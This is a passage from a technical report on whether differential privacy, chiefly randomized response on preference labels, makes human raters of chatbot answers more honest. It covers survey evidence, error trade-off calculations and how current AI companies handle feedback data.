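The three epsilons also apply to different units of data. The exponential mechanism's epsilon applies to one respondent's answer to one question, while randomized response's applies to one training label, which already combines the answers of a whole group. But each question appears 20 times with different wording, and as Qi and colleagues describe the method, randomized response is applied to each copy's label separately. An attacker who saw the 20 randomized labels could guess that the most common one was the group's true answer. With four options at epsilon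 = 1, that guess would be right about nine times in ten, compared with 48% for a single copy. Randomizing each question's answer once and using the result for all 20 wordings would prevent this.

A second test gives a better idea of how much accuracy is lost. Qi and colleagues trained a model to match the spread of opinions in different countries, using a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the untrained model scored 0.686 and the one trained without privacy scored 0.843. With randomized response, the score was 0.748 at epsilon = 1 and 0.836 at epsilon = 5. The model therefore kept about 40% of the improvement at epsilon = 1 and 96% at epsilon = 5, although epsilon = 5 gives little privacy protection.

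### Which results can be compared?

The table brings together the results that have a non-private score to compare with.

| Source and method | Model or data | Epsilon protects | Epsilon | Measure | No privacy | With privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, PrivDPO | Qwen2.5-3B, Anthropic's dialogues | One label | 1 | Accuracy | 64.8% | 63.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues, uncorrected flips | Qwen2.5-3B, Anthropic's dialogues | One label | 1 | Accuracy | 64.8% | 60.3% |
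| Jiang and colleagues, DP-SGD | Qwen2.5-3B, Anthropic's dialogues | One record | 16 | Accuracy | 64% | 55% |
| *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* | GPT2-Large, film reviews | One record | 4 | Reward | 3.45 | 3.20 |
| Qi and colleagues, randomized response | GlobalOpinionQA | One label | 1 | Match with opinions | 0.843 | 0.748 |
| Qi and colleagues, randomized response | Qwen3.5-9B, World Values Survey | One of 20 copies of a group's answer | 16 | Error (lower is better) | 0.092 | 0.089 |

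Only the first two rows can be compared directly, because they share a model, dataset, measure and guarantee. The third row differs only in its guarantee. Its record-level epsilon of 16 is stronger than a label-level epsilon of 1 in that it also covers the text, but weaker in that it lets an attacker shift the odds on a guess by a factor of almost nine million. The remaining rows can only be compared with their own non-private scores.

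The best evidence on accuracy loss under a guarantee of epsilon = 1 per label comes from PrivDPO, which lost 0.2 to 2.7 points in ranking accuracy on about 60,000 to 160,000 labels.

None of these experiments could detect whether privacy makes people label more honestly. The researchers added noise to existing labels, so a promise of differential privacy could not have affected anyone's choices. In UltraFeedback, an AI system supplied the ratings, so fear of exposure could not have affected them. The World Values Survey did promise people anonymity, but the private and non-private models used the same answers. If fear distorted any of the labels, it also distorted the test labels, and a model that learned people's real preferences would have scored worse.

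## Do people answer more truthfully when promised privacy?

To test whether privacy changes what people report, researchers have to offer it before they ask the question. Survey researchers have done this since the 1960s with randomized response, the same method a rater's software would use to randomly flip her labels. Their results are mixed, and the evidence that privacy helps is weaker than it first appears.

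### Warner's argument

In *Randomized Response*, Warner proposed asking reluctant people for less information so that they have less reason to lie. He expected little from interviewers' usual approach of trying harder to win their confidence, because people are reticent with strangers and dislike seeing confidential statements on a sheet of paper with their name on it. In his method, the respondent spins a spinner that the interviewer can't see. It points to group A with a known probability and otherwise to group B, and she says only whether it points to her own group. A "yes" therefore leaves the interviewer unsure which group she belongs to.

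Warner thought it reasonable to expect more cooperation on at least some questions, but he called this "primarily an empirical question" and reported no survey. When he calculated the method's advantage, he assumed that everyone tells the truth once the spinner is in use.

Warner also described a version in which the spinner determines whether the respondent should make a true statement or a false one. The mathematics is the same, but he suspected that people would experience it differently. A rater's software likewise determines at random whether to report her true label or a false one, but she never has to tell the lie herself. Many later surveys use a third version, called forced response, in which a coin flip or die roll determines whether the respondent answers the question or gives a fixed answer, often "yes".

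### Thirty-five years of surveys

Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues (2004), in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, pooled the studies published up to 2000. Only six checked individual answers against records, such as police or welfare files. Everyone in these samples was known to have done what they were asked about, so every denial was false. On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomized response and 49% with other methods.

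That 11-point difference is less reliable than it looks. The 49% figure matches the unweighted average of four methods: face-to-face interviews (42%), telephone interviews (46%), written questionnaires (47%) and computer questionnaires (62%). The last three were each tested only once. Face-to-face interviews were tested five times, and randomized response beat them by only 4 points.

The five studies that made this comparison also disagree. In three of them, randomized response reduced false denials, from 25% to 11%, from 32% to 20%, and from 75% to just over 50%. In the other two it increased them, from 40% to 43% and from 16% to 28%.

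Another 32 studies had no records to check answers against. They compared randomized response with ordinary questions and assumed that whichever method produced more admissions was more accurate. Randomized response produced more admissions on 168 of 226 questions. Its average advantage was 0.28 on a scale based on the normal distribution, enough to raise a 20% admission rate to about 29%. The advantage was 0.39 over face-to-face interviews and 0.24 over self-completed questionnaires, which are closer to rating on a screen.

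The advantage was larger for more sensitive questions. Four raters scored each question from 0 to 4 for how likely people were to give a socially desirable answer, and the average advantage rose from 0.20 for questions scored 1 to 0.40 for those scored 4. One would expect this if the method reduces fear. But results varied far more between studies than chance could explain, even after Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues accounted for sensitivity, study quality and the type of randomizer. They concluded that researchers did not yet have adequate control over the technique.

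### A referendum with a known result

In November 2011, Mississippi voted on a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. In a poll taken the day before, 44% of likely voters said they would oppose it, but 58% voted against it. The poll showed no comparable error elsewhere on the ballot, which suggests that many opponents had hidden their views.

For *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro used public voter records to telephone 2,655 people who had voted, in 19 counties where 65% of votes were against the amendment. Asked directly, only 40% of those who reported a vote said they had voted no. Randomized response gave an estimate of about 63%. After weighting for people who didn't respond, the average error across counties was 24 percentage points for the direct question and 4 for randomized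 response.

This is the strongest evidence for Warner's argument, but the method did not satisfy differential privacy. Each person tossed a coin and answered "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted yes. Anyone who followed these instructions and said "no" therefore revealed for certain that they had voted no, which was the answer people were hiding. Half of the no voters should have got tails and had to reveal their vote. If they answered honestly, the coin must have made them feel safer than they were. People may respond to how private a procedure feels rather than how much it protects them, in which case a small epsilon won't make raters honest unless they also feel protected.

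Some of the apparent honesty may have come from people misunderstanding the instructions. In a practice question, people had to say "yes" if a first coin came up heads or if they had voted at all. According to the records, all of them had voted, so the correct answer was "yes", but about 8% said "no". If 8% of people also said "no" to the main question regardless of their vote, the corrected estimate would be about 51% instead of 63%. Rosenfeld and colleagues doubt this explanation, because counties with more wrong answers to the practice question didn't have higher estimates on the amendment.

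They also asked how the practice toss had landed, and 65% of those who answered said heads, compared with the 50% expected from a fair coin. If the extra heads came from people who never tossed a coin, they calculate an estimate of 55%. Both corrected figures are closer to the true rate of 65% than the 40% obtained by asking directly.

The setting favoured randomized response because Rosenfeld and colleagues chose counties with unexpectedly many "no" votes, to find people with something to hide, and used live interviewers. Only about 5% of the people the researchers tried to reach took part.

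### Crowdworkers who cheated at dice

Höglinger and Jann, in *More is not always better*, tested people more like paid annotators: 6,505 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker received $1 and could win a $2 bonus. Some workers silently predicted the roll of a digital die, rolled it, and reported whether they had been right. Nobody could identify an individual cheat, but only one prediction in six should succeed, so the surplus of claimed wins showed how many people had cheated. The other workers won by rolling a six, and the software recorded their rolls.

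The survey then asked the workers whether they had reported their result honestly. One group answered directly, and the others used one of three kinds of randomized response. Every group first saw the same assurance of privacy, so the experiment measured the effect of adding randomization to an ordinary promise of privacy.

Two of the methods, forced response and one that has some people answer a harmless question instead, gave cheating estimates of 5% or less, no higher than the direct question did. For the game with recorded rolls, the forced-response estimate was slightly negative, which Höglinger and Jann take as a sign that people disobeyed the instructions.

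The third method, the crosswise model, gave an estimate of about 15%. It presents two questions, such as "Did you cheat?" and "Was your mother born in January or February?", and asks only whether the two answers are the same. It produced the most admissions on four of five sensitive topics, so researchers who couldn't check answers against the truth would have judged it the best method.

Höglinger and Jann could check the answers, and found that more cheats admitted cheating, but more honest players appeared to admit it too. None of the three methods was more accurate overall than asking directly.

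False admissions can arise from carelessness alone. If nobody has done something but a tenth of respondents click at random, the correction formula counts half of that tenth as having done it, and the estimate is 5% instead of zero. Random clicking has the same effect on a direct question, but complicated instructions probably cause more of it.

This also weakens the earlier evidence. In the six studies that used records, everybody was guilty, so a careless "yes" counted as an honest answer. The Mississippi study compared totals, so one person's false "no" could cancel another's false "yes".

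### Fear of a false admission

Randomized response can also fail because innocent people refuse to give an answer that would make them look guilty. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments in which the technique often produced fewer admissions than direct questions. In several it was also less accurate, and in some it produced negative estimates.

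Suppose a coin flip assigns half the respondents to say "yes" and the rest to answer truthfully, and no respondent has done anything wrong. Then 50% should say "yes". If a fifth of the people assigned to say "yes" refuse, only 40% of all respondents say it, and the correction formula gives an estimate of −20%.

John and colleagues traced the problem to respondents' concern that others would misread an innocent answer as an admission. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable, or when the question presented it as desirable. Confusion alone can't explain this, because the instructions would be just as confusing for desirable behaviour. A small change to the procedure, meant to ease respondents' concern, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

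Warner's argument considers only people with something to hide, but the random flips that protect them can put others under suspicion. Suppose the woman whose employer is campaigning against the school tax really does prefer answer B, which opposes it. If the developer stores her true label, the record shows that she agrees with her employer. With random flips at epsilon = 1, there is a 27% chance that the record shows A instead, and a manager who started at even odds would then be 73% sure that she supports the tax.

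### What changes when software does the flipping

When software randomly flips a rater's labels, she doesn't have to toss a coin or follow special instructions. She picks the answer she prefers, as she would without the privacy protection. This removes several of the causes of failure, but not the ones that depend on what she believes.

| Problem in surveys | When software flips the label |
|---|---|
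| People misapply the instructions | Disappears, because the rater only has to pick an answer |
| People don't toss the coin, or ignore the result | Disappears, if the rater can't change the outgoing label |
| People refuse to give a forced answer that looks bad | She can't refuse the flip, but she can decline to give a label |
| People fear that others will believe a random answer | Remains |
| People don't understand why the noise protects them | Remains |
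| People distrust whoever is asking | Remains, and may get worse |

Lying wouldn't help the woman who prefers B get B reported, because the software reports B 73% of the time if she picks B and only 27% of the time if she picks A. So the fear that John and colleagues found gives her no reason to submit a false label, though it could still make her skip the question.

Distrust may get worse when software does the randomizing. A person who tosses her own coin knows that the result is random and that nobody else saw it, whereas a rater has to take the developer's word that its software flips labels at the stated rate and doesn't keep the originals. An expert could inspect the code, but most raters would have to rely on the expert.

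Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues cite research in which people who understood randomized response trusted it more and cooperated more. Software makes the procedure easy to follow but also hides it, so a rater may never learn that she has any protection. A developer who wants more honest labels therefore has to explain the random flipping of labels, but the explanation may remind raters that their choices are sensitive.

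None of these studies tests the central model. Warner's premise was that people cooperate more when they reveal less to the person asking. Under the central model, they reveal everything to that person and receive a promise about what will be done with their answers. To a rater, this probably resembles an ordinary promise of confidentiality, which the crowdworkers who answered directly had also received.

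### Willingness to share is not honesty

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, surveyed more than 2,400 people about differential privacy. People cared about the kinds of leaks it prevents, and were more willing to share information when such leaks were less likely. But real-world descriptions of differential privacy raised haphazard expectations, which could be wrong for a particular system. For example, a rater who reads that a developer "adds noise to protect your data" can't tell whether staff will be able to see her true label, which is possible in the central model but not in the local model.

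Even if an accurate explanation made people more willing to share, that wouldn't show they had become more honest, because they could agree to answer and then lie. In Mississippi, about four in five people answered the direct question, but their answers were still far from the official result.

The same study shows how far apart willingness and accuracy can be. Rosenfeld and colleagues also tried a list experiment, in which people hear several statements and report only how many apply to them. The researcher adds the sensitive statement to half of the lists and compares the averages. Only about 2% of people failed to answer, compared with 13% for randomized response and 19% for the direct question. Yet the list experiment's average error was 15 points, nearly four times that of randomized response. (Lying may not be the whole reason, because a statistical check suggested that the method's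 assumptions didn't hold.)

A higher response rate after a privacy notice is weak evidence of better labels. Fewer frightened raters may be abstaining, which would reduce one source of bias. But if the new respondents pick the safe answer instead of the one they prefer, the notice turns abstentions into false labels and makes the bias worse.

### The incentive that remains

Differential privacy limits how much a truthful label can hurt a rater, but it does not remove her reason to lie. Suppose she prefers A and would be harmed if her record showed it. At epsilon = 1, the record shows A with probability 73% if she tells the truth and 27% if she lies, so lying reduces her expected harm by 46% of the full amount, compared with 100% without privacy. At epsilon = 0.1 the reduction is only 5%, so a slight dislike of lying, or a slight wish for the model to reflect her views, could outweigh it.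 The harm itself may also shrink if an employer knows that the record is unreliable. But the benefit of lying reaches zero only when epsilon does, and then the labels contain no information. The benefit also grows if she labels many pairs on the same subject, because the reports together reveal her opinion. By this reasoning, a promise of privacy should make people more honest if they lie reluctantly and understand the protection, but should have little effect on those who care only about their own safety or don't believe the promise.

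### From survey answers to preference labels

These surveys asked people about votes and cheating, so applying their results to preference labels takes some guesswork. People remember how they voted and may have to lie to hide it. A rater comparing two answers makes a judgement on the spot, and she can tell herself that the safe answer really is better written. She may not think of this as lying, so a promise of privacy might not change her choice. But a single choice usually reveals much less than an admission of cheating, so many raters may have little to hide.

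A developer could test this by having the software flip each label with the same probability, but explaining the flipping beforehand to only a randomly chosen half of the raters. Since the noise is the same in both groups, any systematic difference between their preferences after correcting for the flips would come from the explanation. If the explanation makes people more honest, the difference should appear on pairs about politics or health but not on pairs about topics like cake recipes.

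The test would need many raters. Suppose the explanation raises the corrected share for A from 60% to 65%. At epsilon = 1, with one label per rater, the developer would need about 7,300 raters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. Collecting true labels would reduce this to about 1,500 per group, but it would also make the privacy explanation false.

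The developer would also have to avoid mistaking carelessness for honesty, the error that Höglinger and Jann exposed. A confusing explanation could make raters careless, and random clicks pull every share towards 50%. If the reported share for a risky opinion was 20%, carelessness would raise it, just as greater honesty could. It would help to include pairs in which one answer is plainly wrong and nobody has a reason to hide their choice, because carelessness would also lower the share of correct choices on those pairs.

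## When is it worth exchanging fear-driven bias for random error?

A developer who doesn't know how raters would react to a promise of privacy can still calculate how much more honest the raters would have to become to offset the added noise. In the illustrative calculation below, the flip rate follows from epsilon, but the hiding rates are assumed.

### The break-even sample size

Suppose again that 80% of raters truly prefer answer A, which argues for the school tax. The developer wants to estimate this share from *n* labels, one per rater. For any method of collecting them,

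mean squared error = bias² + variance.

If the developer collects labels directly and only 60% of raters report A, the bias is −0.2. The variance of a reported share is share × (1 − share) / *n*, so

direct error = 0.2² + (0.6 × 0.4)/*n* = 0.04 + 0.24/*n*.

Now suppose the raters' software flips labels at random and the developer corrects for the flips. If a share s of raters submits A to the software, the variance of the corrected estimate is

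[s × (1 − s) + e^epsilon / (e^epsilon − 1)²] / *n*.

The first term is ordinary sampling error. The second comes from the flips, and at epsilon = 1 it is 0.92 whatever the raters prefer. If the promise of privacy makes everybody honest, s is 0.8, the bias is zero, and

private error = (0.16 + 0.92)/*n* = 1.08/*n*.

The two errors are equal when 0.04 = 0.84/*n*, which gives *n* = 21. With more labels than that, private collection is more accurate. In general,

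break-even *n* = (private variance per label − direct variance per label) / (direct bias² − private bias²).

| Share reporting A directly | Effect of privacy at epsilon = 1 | Direct error | Private error | Private collection wins beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Full honesty | 0.04 + 0.24/*n* | 1.08/*n* | 21 labels |
| 60% | Removes half the bias | 0.04 + 0.24/*n* | 0.01 + 1.13/*n* | 30 labels |
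| 78% | Full honesty | 0.0004 + 0.17/*n* | 1.08/*n* | 2,300 labels |
| 60% | None | 0.04 + 0.24/*n* | 0.04 + 1.16/*n* | Never |

Reducing the direct bias from 20 points to 2 raises the break-even point about a hundredfold, because the formula squares the bias.

With 100 labels and a direct share of 60%, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 20.6 percentage points for direct collection. For private collection, it is 10.4 points with full honesty, 14.6 if half the bias remains, and 22.7 if nobody becomes more honest. With 10,000 labels, private collection has a typical error of 20.0 points even if nobody becomes more honest, the same as direct collection after rounding. At that size, privacy would be worthwhile if it reduced the 20-point bias by 0.02 points.

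If a privacy promise doesn't change how raters answer, randomly flipping their labels does little harm on a question with many labels, provided those labels were already badly biased. But if the raters were already honest, the flips multiply the typical error by 2.6 at every sample size.

The break-even point also depends on how the developer measures error. If the developer measures error in the reward gap instead of the share, the first row's figure rises from 21 to roughly 40. If only the ranking of the two answers matters, there may be no break-even point. In the earlier example, where 60% prefer A and a quarter of them hide it, only 45% of direct labels favour A, and 100 labels give the correct ranking 13% of the time. If everyone answers honestly and some labels are flipped at random, 54.6% of reports favour A, so even a single report is more likely than a direct label to give the correct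 ranking, and 100 reports do so about 80% of the time.

### How much bias is enough?

Warner made the same comparison in 1965, for 1,000 respondents. In one example, 60% of people belong to group A, and a tenth of those in group B claim to be in A, which biases the direct estimate by 4 points. If the spinner makes people tell the truth 60% of the time (epsilon = 0.41), the mean squared error is 3.4 times that of direct questions. At 90% (epsilon = 2.2), it is about a fifth of the error from direct questions. Warner called the advantages "potential" because these figures assume that people are fully honest when using the spinner. QuantEcon's *Randomized Response Surveys* provides code for repeating his comparison with other values.

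His tables also show that fear alone doesn't justify the exchange. When the population is evenly split and both groups lie equally often, the false answers cancel out, so the direct estimate is unbiased. Randomization that has people answer truthfully 60% of the time then multiplies the error by 25. This holds even when half of each group lies, although the direct estimate would then be 50% whatever the true share was, and is correct here only because the true share happens to be 50%.

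*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) does a similar calculation for list experiments, which Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested in Mississippi. A list experiment is more accurate than a direct question only if the direct question's bias exceeds 5.5 points with 1,000 respondents, or 4 points with 2,000. Random flips at epsilon = 1 add less noise than a list, so by the formula above the thresholds for the tax question are about 3 and 2 points.

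The 20-point bias in the example is high. Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with list experiments from three decades and found that the bias was typically below 10 points, and close to zero on some subjects. (A later errata note corrects ten numbers but leaves the conclusions unchanged.) The Mississippi referendum study, however, found a bias even larger than 20 points. These surveys covered subjects such as prejudice and vote buying, which are much more sensitive than most preference labels.

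A developer would also find it hard to confirm that the bias is large enough to justify switching, even when it is. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 respondents, a comparison of the two methods has an 80% chance of detecting a bias only if it exceeds 16 points, almost three times the break-even value. The same problem arises with randomly flipped labels. If direct labels are off by 2 points, private collection is more accurate beyond 2,300 labels, but a developer would need about 25,000 labels of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

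Privacy also doesn't remove biases unrelated to fear. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Privacy wouldn't correct for such annotators, or stop the raters in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* from misreporting to influence the final model. If another bias pushes in the opposite direction from fear, removing only the fear can increase the error. Suppose fear lowers the share of raters choosing A by 10 points and a preference for longer answers raises it by 10. Direct labels would then give the correct share by accident, while private labels would overstate it by 10 points.

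### From one question to a reward model

The break-even point of 21 labels applies to estimating a single share. A reward model with *d* weights estimates *d* quantities, and its average variance across the dataset's pairs grows roughly in proportion to *d*. For the 2,048 weights of a small model's last layer, the break-even point would be around 43,000 labels if fear lowered the share for A by 20 points on every pair.

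But most pairs aren't sensitive. If only one pair in 20 has this bias and the software randomly flips labels on all of them, the average squared bias is a twentieth as large, and the break-even point rises to about 940,000 labels. Flipping labels only on sensitive topics, such as politics and health, would make more sense. Label DP permits this because it treats prompts as known, so a rule that depends only on the prompt reveals nothing about the label. Labels on other topics would have no protection, and raters would have to agree that those topics were harmless.

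The calculation also assumes one label per rater. If each rater gives 100 labels on the same subject and the total epsilon must stay at 1, each label gets an epsilon of 0.01. The break-even point then rises from 21 labels from 21 raters to about 250,000 labels from 2,500 raters. Randomized response therefore works better with more raters and fewer labels from each.

### Whom do raters fear?

Privacy reduces bias only if it changes what raters expect to happen to them. According to Blair and colleagues, a respondent misreports because of a question's sensitivity only if four things are true:

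- She has some person or organization in mind when she answers.
- She thinks they can learn her answer, at least approximately.
- She thinks she knows which answer they prefer.
- She expects a different answer to have a cost, such as embarrassment, a fine or violence.

Differential privacy affects only the second belief, and only if the rater trusts the guarantee and it covers the party she fears. That party may be the rater herself. Blair and colleagues point out that list experiments don't help people who misreport to protect their self-image, because respondents still know their own answers. Random flips have the same limitation, so if a rater doesn't want to admit to herself that she prefers an answer, a smaller epsilon won't change her choice.

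The central model has a clear advantage in noise. Suppose the developer collects true labels and adds Laplace noise to the count at epsilon = 1. This adds only 2/*n*² to the mean squared error. If raters become fully honest, the break-even point falls from 21 labels to 6 when direct labels are off by 20 points, and from 2,300 to about 58 when they are off by 2. (Training a whole reward model privately takes more noise than publishing one count.)

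But the central model doesn't protect raters from the developer. If the woman whose employer is campaigning against the tax labels for that employer, a promise about the released model gives her no reason to stop hiding her preference. If every hidden label is due to fear of the developer, the full 20-point bias remains.

Suppose instead that half of the hidden labels come from raters who fear outsiders, and half from raters who fear the developer. If everyone believes the guarantee, the central model leaves a bias of 10 points and the local model leaves none. The local model is then more accurate with more than about 85 labels, despite its extra noise. A developer that doesn't know whom its raters fear should find out before choosing a model.

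### Papers that model lying and noise together

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) describes privacy noise as "controllable" because the developer chooses how often labels flip. The paper contrasts this noise with corruption, in which an adversary inspects the data and changes up to a fraction alpha of the labels in any way. Raters who hide their preferences cause a milder form of corruption, since they don't coordinate to do as much damage as possible.

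When the comparisons cover the features well and the false labels enter before the random flips, their bound on the estimation error is proportional to

alpha + c × sqrt(ln(1/rho)/*n*), where c = (e^epsilon + 1)/(e^epsilon − 1)

and rho is the allowed chance that the bound fails. As in Weng and colleagues' bound, more labels shrink only the second term. The bound holds for both RLHF and DPO under simplifying assumptions, and the trainer doesn't need to know alpha. However, alpha is fixed. In this model nobody becomes more honest when epsilon falls, so privacy can only increase the error. To describe fear, alpha would have to depend on epsilon, and privacy would then lower the bound whenever alpha fell by more than the noise term rose.

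In *Buying Private Data without Verification* (Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues, 2014), people's choices depend on how well their privacy is protected. Each person has one sensitive bit, such as an HIV diagnosis, and can report it truthfully, lie or decline to take part. The harm to a person from taking part is at most epsilon times a personal coefficient, which is larger for people who care more about privacy. Adding noise directly reduces the survey's accuracy, but it also lowers epsilon, which can restore accuracy by increasing participation.

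Ghosh and colleagues use payments as well as privacy to make people honest. They pay each participant according to how well her report predicts a noisy average of the other reports. Her own answer gives her some evidence about how others will answer, so if the others are honest, she predicts best by reporting truthfully. With suitable payments, honesty becomes an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if enough others tell the truth. *Truthful Linear Regression* (2015) studies a similar problem for fitting a linear model, which is closer to training a reward model.

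This would be hard to apply to preference labels because the surveyor must know in advance how likely each answer is, and a chatbot developer has thousands of different questions. Ghosh and colleagues also assume that people trust the surveyor and fear only other participants and outsiders. Their model therefore corresponds to central privacy and leaves out the raters who most need local privacy.

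Without payments, a rater needs some other reason to tell the truth. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) describes a private procedure for choosing between two outcomes in which truth-telling is best for anyone who values one outcome over the other by more than 2 × epsilon. Differential privacy ensures that telling the truth harms a rater's privacy by at most that much more than lying would. A resident who cares strongly about what the model writes about taxes might meet this condition at epsilon = 1, but a paid annotator with no interest in the subject might need a much smaller epsilon.

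Such models have some experimental support. Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), in *Eliciting private information with noise*, analysed randomized response as a game and had people play it. Randomized response increased truth-telling, even when an honest answer made others think worse of the person who gave it. But they found that the game has a great many equilibria, so theory can't predict from epsilon alone how honest people will be.

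### Does privacy add a bias of its own?

Random flips bias the estimate if the developer doesn't correct for them. With full honesty at epsilon = 1, 63.9% of reports favour A, so the uncorrected estimate is off by 16 points. This is still better than the 60% from direct collection. With fewer than about 33 labels, the uncorrected estimate also beats the corrected one because it has less variance. With more labels, the developer should make the correction. Developers can't correct direct labels this way because they don't know the hiding rate.

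Gradient clipping is a more serious concern, but it biases DP-SGD, not randomized response, and a developer who trains only the last layer can avoid it. *A Bias-Accuracy-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation* (2023) examines the general conflict between low bias, low error and strong privacy. That conflict is milder for a single preference label, which is either zero or one and so has no extreme values to clip. But a developer who trains a whole language model with DP-SGD may still exchange fear-driven bias for another lasting bias.

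### Can rare preferences survive the noise?

Suppose only 5% of raters prefer A. With 100 labels at epsilon = 1, the corrected share has a standard deviation of 9.8 points, about twice the share. The developer needs about 1,550 labels to reduce this to 2.5 points, compared with 76 honest labels collected directly. On a topic that appears in only a few hundred comparisons, the noise would hide this minority.

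However, direct collection may hide it too, because people with unusual preferences often have the most to fear. If all of them report B, direct collection measures their share as zero, however many labels the developer collects. Private collection is then more accurate beyond about 390 labels, provided everyone answers honestly. If only half of them report B, that threshold rises to about 1,500. Privacy can therefore help a developer learn about a frightened minority, but only on questions that many people answer.

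A more accurate estimate of the share of raters who prefer A doesn't necessarily change the model's answers much. If 5% prefer A, an ordinary reward model ranks B far ahead even when every label is honest.

### How small should epsilon be?

The answer depends on how raters' honesty changes with epsilon. Suppose they hide their preferences at any epsilon above some threshold and are fully honest at or below it. The developer should set epsilon at the threshold, because a smaller value adds noise without making anyone more honest. For the question where 60% report A directly, the break-even point is 3 labels if the threshold is 2, 21 if it is 1, 96 if it is 0.5 and about 2,500 if it is 0.1.

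Raters might instead respond gradually. Suppose the 20-point bias shrinks in proportion to the benefit of lying, which at epsilon = 1 is 46% of what it would be without privacy. The table shows the resulting error in percentage points.

| Epsilon | Remaining bias | Typical error, 1,000 labels | Typical error, 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 15.2 | 15.4 | 15.2 |
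| 1 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 8.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 31.7 | 3.3 |

Of these values, 0.5 is best with 1,000 labels and 0.1 is best with 100,000. More labels reduce the noise but not the remaining bias, so a developer with more data can use stronger privacy.

Raters may not respond to the value of epsilon at all, since few people know what it means. If the promise of privacy alone makes them answer honestly, the developer would get the most accurate labels by choosing the largest epsilon it can use without objection, even though that would barely protect the raters.

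## Is private preference collection in use, and what would it require?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve the right to train on the feedback that users give their chatbots, but none states that it applies differential privacy to this feedback. The closest deployed systems are Apple's and Google's, which measure how people use AI features. These systems release noisy totals and don't collect judgments of answers.

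### What happens after a thumbs up

The table gives the consumer terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's terms come from *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in August 2026. Anthropic's come from *Is my data used for model training?*, an undated page, as it stood on 21 August 2026. Google's come from the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* of 29 June 2026 and from its answers to privacy questions, updated on 15 July.

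| Company | What a click lets the company use for training | Stated protection | Stored for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The whole conversation | Reduces the personal information in training data | No period given |
| Anthropic | The whole conversation | Separates feedback from the user ID and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations | Up to 5 years |
| Google, if the user has turned off "Keep Activity" | The feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files | Disconnects reviewed feedback from the account | Up to 3 years |

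Anthropic announced the five-year period in *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) and said there that it uses automated tools to filter or obfuscate sensitive data. Trained staff read feedback for Google, so Google presumably receives the true label.

OpenAI applies its terms even to users who have opted out of training, and turning off "Keep Activity" at Google normally keeps a user's future chats out of training. A cautious user who has opted out therefore puts a conversation back into training by clicking thumbs up. Her safest choice is never to click, so the terms may increase the number of missing labels. Businesses have more control because, according to Anthropic's page for commercial customers, the owner of an organization's account can switch off the feedback buttons.

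Any of these companies could add noise during training without mentioning it on a help page, but a privacy guarantee can't make raters more honest if they don't know about it.

The protections the companies do describe have no epsilon. For example, removing a user ID leaves the conversation text, from which a colleague might still recognize the engineer with Parkinson's disease. Removing the ID can also hinder differential privacy, because a trainer needs to know which labels came from the same person to limit that person's total influence.

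### Devices that vote on synthetic emails

In *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025), Apple explains how it learns what people's emails are about without collecting any. The method works as follows:

1. A language model writes many synthetic messages on different topics, such as an invitation to play tennis, without access to anyone's email.
2. Apple converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as language, topic and length. It sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics.
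3. Each device computes embeddings for a few of its owner's recent emails and finds the synthetic message closest to them.
4. The device reports its choice with noise, so the report may name a different message at random.
5. Apple counts the reports and keeps the messages that devices chose most often. It can then write variations, such as an invitation to play soccer, and hold another round.

Apple uses the surviving messages to train or test features such as email summaries. It gives no epsilon for this system. For a similar system that finds popular prompts for custom emoji, Apple says only that hundreds of people must use a term before it can discover the term. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, which covers older features, lists an epsilon of 2, 4 or 8 per contribution, with one or two contributions a day. Under its privacy notice of 14 September 2026, Apple can still collect trends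 from people who share analytics, using unspecified "privacy-preserving techniques".

The method closely resembles randomized response, but the votes aren't preference labels. Software finds the nearest message by a fixed rule, so the owner makes no judgement that they could misreport. Apple's experience therefore can't show whether privacy makes raters more honest. Apple also needs to find only the most popular messages, whereas a reward model has to learn how strongly people prefer one answer to another, often from a single label per pair.

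*POPri* (2025) uses DPO, a method for training on preference labels, with scores from users' devices. The devices score several synthetic texts for each prompt, and the server pairs a higher-scoring text with a lower-scoring one for training. A high score means that the text resembles the user's data, not that the user likes it.

### Analysis inside secure hardware

Google has deployed a system that collects data without noise and adds the noise on a server. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe its use in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Pixel phones. If users have agreed to share data, their phones encrypt some transcripts and upload them to a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor. The operator can't read its memory, and outsiders can verify which program it is running. Inside it, a language model sorts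 the transcripts into topics, and Google receives only noisy counts.

The same hardware can run a language model that rates the app's summaries. This is closer to preference collection than Apple's system is, but in both systems the judgements come from software rather than people.

Lagzdin and Ramage give the guarantee as epsilon = 1 per user. However, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) state in the system's technical paper, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, that the guarantee currently applies per upload. The two descriptions agree only if each user contributes one upload. Google has since turned to training models on such data, as Google Research describes in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (October 2026).

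### Where to add the noise

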